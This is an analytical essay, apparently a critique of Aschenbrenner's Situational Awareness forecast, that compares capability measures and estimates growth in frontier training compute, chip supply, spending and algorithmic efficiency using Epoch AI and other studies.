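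| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School age | preschooler | elementary schooler | no label | smart high-schooler |
| Time horizon (original tasks) | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 36 seconds | 5.4 minutes |
| ECI | no score | 104.6 (InstructGPT) | 118.6 | 125.8 |

On the ECI, InstructGPT and GPT-4 are 21 points apart, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was smaller than the step before it on the ECI and larger on the time horizon. The ECI score rose 14 points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and only 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the time horizon doubled twice in the first step and 3.2 times in the second. A forecaster who used the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the unit would therefore get a large unit from the time horizon and a small one from the ECI.

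Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The ECI intervals are 80 to 112 for InstructGPT, 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4, so the two steps could easily be the same size. Some of the disagreement may also be real, since METR's longer tasks require a model to act over many steps, while many of the older benchmarks only require it to answer questions.

The two measures agree better over the full span from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb, dating from the index's launch, that about 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 21-point gain equals about four doublings, compared with 5.2 on METR's original tasks and 4.5 on the revised ones. Extending the rule back to GPT-2 would make the full jump 32 to 35 points, but this is a guess because the rule comes from much later models.

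The ECI, like a school age, reduces uneven abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues accept this for simplicity, but they can check how much it distorts. Their fit underestimates several Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimates them on GeoBench, which involves images. The ECI also addresses the problem of spacing, though partly by assumption. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because the formula makes it shift the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not grow in proportion to the index.

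### How much of the jump came from post-training

All of these comparisons are between GPT-2, a base model, and a model that had been through extensive post-training, so some of the visible difference does not come from effective compute as Aschenbrenner counts it.

Situational Awareness cites METR results that suggest how much unhobbling contributed to the jump. GPT-2 would presumably have scored zero on METR's multi-step tasks. GPT-4's base model, with several orders of magnitude more effective compute, reached only 5 percent. Post-training before release raised GPT-4's score to 20 percent, and later improvements raised it to nearly 40.

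The same post-training and tools would have done very little for GPT-2, which had few latent abilities to release, so the figures don't mean that pretraining supplied only an eighth of the ability. The contributions multiply more than they add, so any split into percentages depends on the order in which you apply them. But the figures do show that effective compute doesn't account for the whole jump, at least for tasks that take several steps.

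Post-training also improves scores on ordinary tests, though less dramatically. Situational Awareness reports that it raised GPT-4's score after release from about 50 to 72 percent on MATH, and from about 40 to 50 percent on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, human raters liked a small model trained on their feedback as much as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Those ratings measure how pleasant the answers are to use rather than how much the model knows, but the impressions behind the school-age comparisons must have included a good deal of both.

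METR's time horizons have the same problem. GPT-4 could run commands and Python code and reason in writing before each action, while GPT-2 only answered the short questions. GPT-3's stand-in had the tools but often could not use them, because it failed to format its commands correctly even after a reminder. Kwa and colleagues list better tool use among the main reasons horizons have grown. That difference may help explain why the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks so large on their scale. The ECI comparison is cleaner, since InstructGPT had also been through post-training, but it covers only the later part of the jump.

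Aschenbrenner cites a survey by Epoch AI which found that techniques such as tools and scaffolding typically improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, or 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. If unhobbling contributed that much to the first jump, the visible improvement took the equivalent of roughly 5.2 to 7.5 orders of magnitude, not 4.5 to 6. A forecaster who credits all of the improvement to compute and algorithms then overestimates the effect of each order of magnitude by between an eighth and a third. The jump from 5 to 20 percent suggests that the error is larger for agentic work, the kind an automated researcher would do.

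## How fast training compute has grown since GPT-4

The first input to the forecast is physical training compute. Most leading developers don't disclose how much they use for their best models, so any measure of growth since GPT-4 depends on outside estimates, which vary widely in quality.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the estimate is a simple multiplication: six FLOP per parameter per token, times the number of passes through the data. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training in mid-2025, had 288 billion active parameters and a training set of 30 trillion tokens:

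6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the developer keeps the size secret, the hardware offers another route. Training compute also equals the number of chips × the running time × the chip's peak speed × utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of a large run waiting for memory and for each other, so utilisation is usually 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100:

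2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

When a company discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its public benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Because these estimates are derived from capability, they can't be used to test Aschenbrenner's argument about how much capability increases with compute, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of that kind of analysis.

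Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by the width of their 90 percent intervals: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it had only secondhand reports. Taken literally, that interval means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than any model Epoch AI had listed by mid-2025. The real uncertainty is surely smaller. Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4 spans a factor of five, but even that is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or more than a year of growth.

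### Five times a year

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The trend covers models that ranked among the top five in training compute. Aschenbrenner assumed 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. Between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027, training compute would grow by 3.4 orders of magnitude at Epoch AI's rate and 2.4 at Aschenbrenner's.

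Companies have used more chips, run them for longer and bought faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these from 2018 on:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.23 |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.18 |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.15 |

The growth rates for the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip multiply to about 3.6 times a year. A direct fit to total training compute over the same period gives 4.2 times a year. The two figures differ because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. For the models that have all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. More chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have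 improved by about 10 percent a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

The cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips and the length of the run. This explains why cost has grown only a little more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimates that cost has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year.

### What companies have added since GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's rate gives a line to compare later models with. Starting from Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, it predicts the following compute after t years:

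C(t) = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5t)

The table compares several later models with that line at their release dates. The last three columns are in orders of magnitude.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Above GPT-4 | Essay's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.34 | 0.96 | +0.38 |
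| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.48 | 0.98 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.85 | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.38 | 1.16 | +0.22 |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | April 2026 | about 10²⁷ | 1.68 | 1.53 | +0.15 |

The largest runs have stayed a little ahead of the essay's line. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend at the time implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But the lead has been shrinking. Measured from GPT-4, compute grew by 0.69 orders of magnitude a year up to Grok-3, 0.59 up to Grok 4 and 0.55 up to Mythos. The last rate is 3.5 times a year, closer to Aschenbrenner's assumption than to Epoch AI's trend. This slower growth is compatible with Epoch AI's trend because GPT-4 used unusually much compute for its time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the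 spring of 2026 is roughly on the long-run trend line, but growth of 5 times a year from GPT-4 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁷.

The number for Mythos is the weakest in the table, an outside guess based on electricity. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Anthropic gave 300 megawatts to one training run, it could power chips with a combined peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and three months at 40 percent utilisation would yield 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its capacity the run used, or for how long. Doubling or halving either assumption changes the result by 0.3 orders of magnitude, twice the margin by which Mythos exceeds the essay's line.

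The calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Lee assumes GPT-4 was trained with 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts both equally. A company that switches to 8-bit training can therefore add up to 0.3 orders of magnitude to its compute count without buying more chips. If Anthropic made that switch and compute were counted in 16-bit operations, Mythos would be slightly below the line.

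Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute can differ by a factor of three. The table uses 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from Epoch AI's list of large models. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supposes for illustration that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5, and puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 almost exactly on the essay's line instead of half an order of magnitude below it.

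Estimates for the newest models are scarcer still. Similar hardware reasoning puts Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's Claude 5 family, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. For GPT-6, OpenAI's largest site suggests how much compute was possible. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to have about 400,000 Nvidia chips in 2026, with a combined peak of 10²¹ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI used all of them for three months at 40 percent utilisation, it could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. It may not have done so, since it could also use the site for experiments or for serving customers.

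An independent audit of *Situational Awareness* made the same comparison in June 2025, a year after the essay was published. It started from the same figure for GPT-4, projected growth of half an order of magnitude a year, and compared the result with Epoch AI's estimates for that month. Grok-3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the projection, Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below it, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were between 0.2 and 0.5 below. The audit concluded that Aschenbrenner's rate remained plausible, with wide error bars.

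That verdict is fair, but two of the audit's choices make the essay look more accurate than it was. Llama 4 Behemoth was 0.76 orders of magnitude below the line, and the audit suggested that counting overheads such as communication between chips could close most of the gap. But communication adds little arithmetic, and the estimate for GPT-4 doesn't include such overheads either, so Behemoth's shortfall should count in full. The audit also counted Grok-3 as evidence for the overall trend, although xAI was using a very large training run to catch up with companies that had better methods. It had to omit OpenAI's o-series and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models at the time, because no one had a usable estimate for them.

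The audit also found that the largest confirmed training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, a third to a half of what Aschenbrenner's projection implied for mid-2025. Companies have since made up that shortfall. He projected a cluster equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis site owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, now has the capacity of 1.5 million.

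The choice of model matters more than any of these corrections. Aschenbrenner's argument needs growth in the compute used to train the most capable models, and for a long time those were not the largest. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of less than half an order of magnitude, while the essay's trend line had risen by 1.25. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked the most capable model rather than the largest would have concluded in September 2025 that compute was far behind schedule. Mythos narrowed that gap because it was both very large and very capable.

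### Experiments and post-training

Aschenbrenner's count leaves out experiments, which use more of a company's research compute than final training runs do. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. Epoch AI matched each company's spending over a period with the training compute of the models it released a quarter later.

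OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, as assumed here, it would account for only 4 percent of that. The budget grew to about $9 billion in 2025, even though OpenAI's flagship model that year probably took less compute to train than the previous one. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users.

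OpenAI's total capacity has also grown faster than its known training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the company's power disclosures into the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. With a million H100s, a company could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. Leaving experiments out of the count is consistent with the definition of effective compute, but it omits compute that companies could move to a bigger final run, or that they use to find better algorithms.

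Leaving out post-training is harder to justify, because it is part of making the final model. The omission made little difference until recently. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, companies could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months.

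Estimates for recent models rarely include post-training compute, since companies seldom disclose it. The resulting error is smaller than the growth rate suggests. If post-training matches pretraining, total compute doubles, which is only 0.3 orders of magnitude. But once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in post-training raises the total 5.5-fold, and a count that leaves it out misses most of the compute. Epoch AI also notes that when a company uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

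### How long a run can usefully last

Longer runs have supplied a third of the growth in training compute, and they can't keep getting longer. A company that starts a run early gets more computing time before its deadline, but commits itself to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms get 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, the result of a run of length L is then proportional to:

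L × e^(−gL), where g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year

This is largest when L = 1/g, so the best length is about 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for the largest language models have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that pace they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, or 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. This is still slightly more than Aschenbrenner assumed. Companies could compensate by adding chips faster or by connecting several sites for one run. In the formula, faster algorithmic progress makes g larger and the best run shorter, so his two drivers can work against each other. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, the best run would last less than six months.

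### How many chips are left to take

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Capital spending by the large cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, and a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, which together give the same 2.5-fold growth.

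Leading AI companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers probably less than half, Epoch AI estimates. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples:

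share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The leading companies would have about 36 percent of the world total by the end of 2027, 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with new chip sales, they would reach 51 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent about a year later. Either way, they could keep growing until the essay's date, but not for long afterwards. Once they have taken most of the supply, quadrupling compute each year would require AI capital spending to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion.

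Data centres also take time to build, about two years for one at gigawatt scale. No site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to Epoch AI posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. By January 2028, Meta's Hyperion should have capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100s, more than twice that of Colossus 2.

These capacities can be used to check Aschenbrenner's forecast that physical compute would very likely grow by 2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and plausibly by close to 3. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 can perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, would take the whole site about six weeks. A run ten times as large would take more than 13 months, well past the best length for a training run. With 8-bit arithmetic it would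 take a little under seven months, but SpaceXAI would have to give up every other use of the site, part of which it has agreed to rent to Anthropic. Hyperion could do the larger run in five and a half months with 16-bit arithmetic, but a run started there in January 2028 would not finish until that summer. So 2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 looks safe, while 3 would need several sites working together or one site used entirely for the run for months.

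Power is less of a constraint. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data center campuses companies were already discussing for 2030 would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Spending in 2026

So far, a lack of money has not held the leading companies back. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's total for the first half of 2026, and in the third quarter it spent more than that, nearly $10 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

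Spending overstates the growth in computing power when scarcity raises chip prices. Epoch AI found that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it attributes mainly to compute bought at short notice. Anthropic says this compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, partly to replace those short-term deals. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up 47 percent in three months, so it will need years of further growth to meet those commitments.

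The cloud companies that own most of the chips have less financial slack. Their capital spending is on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that, by the third quarter, five of them would together have capital spending higher than what their operations bring in. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep up the pace. An August case study of Anthropic, listed on the same page, nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

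Demand from customers may slow the growth of training runs sooner than limits on borrowing do, because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training. Epoch AI estimates that demand for the text models produce is growing about 10 times a year, while the capacity to serve it grows 3 to 4 times. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Serving users also brings in the revenue that pays for the chips.

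## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Outsiders can estimate a company's compute from its chips or electricity use. They can't measure algorithmic efficiency this way, so researchers infer it from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. An estimate made this way also includes any errors in the other measurements. If a company used twice as much compute as outsiders believe, its methods will look twice as efficient as they are.

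Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year. Published central estimates range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times. Some of that spread is error, and some is because researchers have used the same name for different measurements.

### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and track how fast the minimum compute needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's score and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year.

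Hernandez and Brown's rate depends heavily on the score chosen as the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that a harder or easier threshold could change the rate by about a factor of ten. Early networks can reach an easy threshold with just a bit more compute, so better methods save little. The same networks might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, in which case nearly all the progress is credited to better methods.

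The other method is to fit one formula to many models at once. In its simplest form:

P = a + b × log C + g × t

P is performance, C is training compute and t is the date in years. The fit estimates b, the gain from each order of magnitude of compute, and g, the yearly gain among models that use the same compute. A year of better methods therefore raises performance as much as g/b orders of magnitude of extra compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and models that use the same compute gain 5 points a year, g/b is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is Aschenbrenner's rate.

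This avoids picking a threshold, because the formula in effect averages over all of them. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method also needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Dividing by b is another weakness, because a researcher who underestimates how much compute helps will overestimate how fast algorithms improve. Several of the disagreements below stem from this.

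### The two studies behind the essay

Aschenbrenner relied on two studies that used the second method. In the one on image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu took 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and related each model's accuracy to its year, its compute and the number of images it trained on. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold fall each year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold. Nearly all of the improvement came from better use of compute, and they found no clear gain in how much a network learned from the same number of images.

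Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for text. They collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Performance meant how well a model predicted passages from Wikipedia and from an older collection of newspaper text. Their formula extends the Chinchilla scaling law by letting each of a model's N parameters and D training tokens count for more as the years pass:

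error = K₁ / (N × eⁿᵗ)^α + K₂ / (D × eᵐᵗ)^β

Here n and m are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and data, and K₁, K₂, α and β are fitted constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + m even if a developer adds no chips.

They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Combining the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

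Over four years, the two central estimates add 1.6 and 1.7 orders of magnitude, a little less than the 2 that Aschenbrenner counts. Forecasters still use a figure close to his. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to one order of magnitude of effective compute a year.

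The 8.4-month estimate is probably less certain than it looks. The study covers only pretraining, and its method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, since either one reduces the amount of data a model needs. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues never observed even a 10,000-fold saving between models in their data. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, reported that the 95 percent interval for the annual rate widened to between 1.5 and 64 times after an update to the data.

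### Estimates from newer models

Most of the models in those two studies are too old or too small to provide much evidence about the systems that matter for the forecast. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues studied recent models, using the combined capability score that became the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also estimated b more carefully, using families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, so that only compute varied within a family.

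Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. On the study's original scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points of capability on average. The most capable models meanwhile gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained. The annual improvement in efficiency is then:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If efficiency improved by a factor of 6 a year, it would add 3.1 orders of magnitude in four years, 50% more than Aschenbrenner's best guess. But this estimate of how much of the industry's progress comes from better software relies on twelve models from one company, and it varies widely by model family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because extra compute seems to have helped less in the Llama 3.1 family. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 to 50.

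The result also depends on which models count as leading. The rate is a factor of 6 a year for models that were the most capable at their release, and a factor of 9 for models with the best methods for their compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used far more data: 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all scored on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Its formula includes a separate efficiency level for each major developer. The efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold per year.

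They found much larger differences between models of the same age. The least efficient developer would have needed 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient. Even after they controlled for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If shared progress raises efficiency 3.5 times a year, a 61-fold gap equals more than three years of that progress. Such wide differences make it hard to give a single figure for AI's efficiency at a given date, and the estimated trend could depend heavily on which models are included.

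### What falling prices measure

Aschenbrenner used falling prices as supporting evidence, and later researchers have measured them much more carefully. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model writes so much before it answers that it can be expensive even at a low price per token.

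From April 2024 to October 2025, the price of achieving a given score on science, mathematics and software benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of this came from sellers cutting their margins and from cheaper hardware, not from better algorithms. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve, so competition should already keep prices near cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about a factor of 3 a year.

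The threshold problem also applies here. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA PhD-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group. The software engineering data included only 21 prices, too few to rule out zero progress.

The rate of 3 times a year measures savings in inference, the compute a model uses when it answers, so it doesn't confirm the older estimates for training. Companies can get these savings by using more training compute, either to train a small model for much longer than recommended under the Chinchilla rule or to train it on a larger model's answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in inference obtained this way requires 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices could therefore fall quickly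 even if training efficiency did not improve.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The fastest estimates come from the first method, applied to recent models. Scher's 2025 analysis, which Ho's review includes, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with a capability index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the levels, and by a factor close to 60 in an average weighted towards levels with more data.

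This is the rate of catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once some company has reached it. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends instead on progress at the frontier, meaning how much further better methods take the best models than compute alone would have. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible. They may also know roughly how the leader reached it, and they can train on the leader's output.

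Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation only works once the larger model exists. Epoch AI notes that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation makes that run's abilities available with less compute, but it does not give developers a way to surpass them with another 10²⁵ FLOP. In the formula for effective compute, distillation would raise A for followers but not for the leader.

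Two Alibaba models illustrate both distinctions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. But the newer model also used more compute to run because it reasoned at length before answering, so part of the apparent saving in training had moved to inference.

Two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok-3, inflate Scher's estimate less than one might expect. They used so much compute for what they could do that almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Without them, the median stays at 16× per year and the weighted average falls from 57× to 44×.

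A related problem, which is harder to fix, is that the data omit models whose compute nobody can estimate well, such as OpenAI's o1. o1 may well have reached Grok-3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the later fall in required compute less steep. GPT-4 is also the first model in the data to pass any of the four lowest levels, but models trained with less compute had probably passed some of them before, so the lines for some of those levels probably start too high.

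The method is fragile because its estimates vary widely between capability levels. One level gives an efficiency gain of about 2 times a year, and another gives 30,000 times. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. But this gap reflects the difference between two companies rather than research done in that month.

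Mertens and colleagues' data contain both kinds of progress. The least compute a major developer needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or about 7-fold a year. If smaller developers are included, it fell 8,000-fold, or nearly 90-fold a year. The shared trend in the same set of models was 3.5-fold a year.

At the frontier they reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. I would not put much weight on that share. Their best model for the first period is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 appeared in the same period and was far more capable. They also put the growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 at almost 5,000-fold. Training Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP (70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens), so GPT-4.5 would have taken around 4 × 10²⁷, at least 20 times the outside estimates.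 Those estimates imply 75- to 240-fold growth. That is still well above the 7.5-fold shared gain in efficiency, so compute probably did contribute more than efficiency between these two models, but by a smaller margin than they found.

The conclusion changes again when the comparison starts from GPT-4. Over the next two and a half years, training compute grew so little among most of the best models that most of their improvement must have come from something else.

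### Whitfill's objection

The statistical studies assume that every developer in a given year has equally good methods and data, which is plainly false. In the formula of the 2024 language-model study, for example, efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how differences between developers affect the estimates.

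Developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose Anthropic's methods are so much better than xAI's that it can release the stronger model with a modest amount of data. It then has little reason to use more. A researcher who compares the two models sees that the one trained on far more data did no better, and concludes that data doesn't help much. In the simple formula, this makes the estimate of b too small and the estimate of g/b too large.

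The fit can also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the most data tend to have the best methods, it attributes to data gains that came from the methods. Whitfill simulated both kinds of error with a true improvement of 45 percent a year in the use of data. The fit gave an estimate of 93 percent when better methods went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they went with more (+0.5).

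Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate of efficiency growth is too high. In that study, the exponent that describes how fast error falls with more data is about 0.04. Experiments in which one team trains many models with the same methods give about 0.37, roughly nine times as large. If the larger value is right and nothing else changes, the study's estimated growth rate is about nine times too high.

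That correction divides the orders of magnitude by nine, so the study's 0.43 a year, a 2.7-fold yearly gain, would become 0.05, or 1.1-fold. Over four years, algorithms would add 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on chips.

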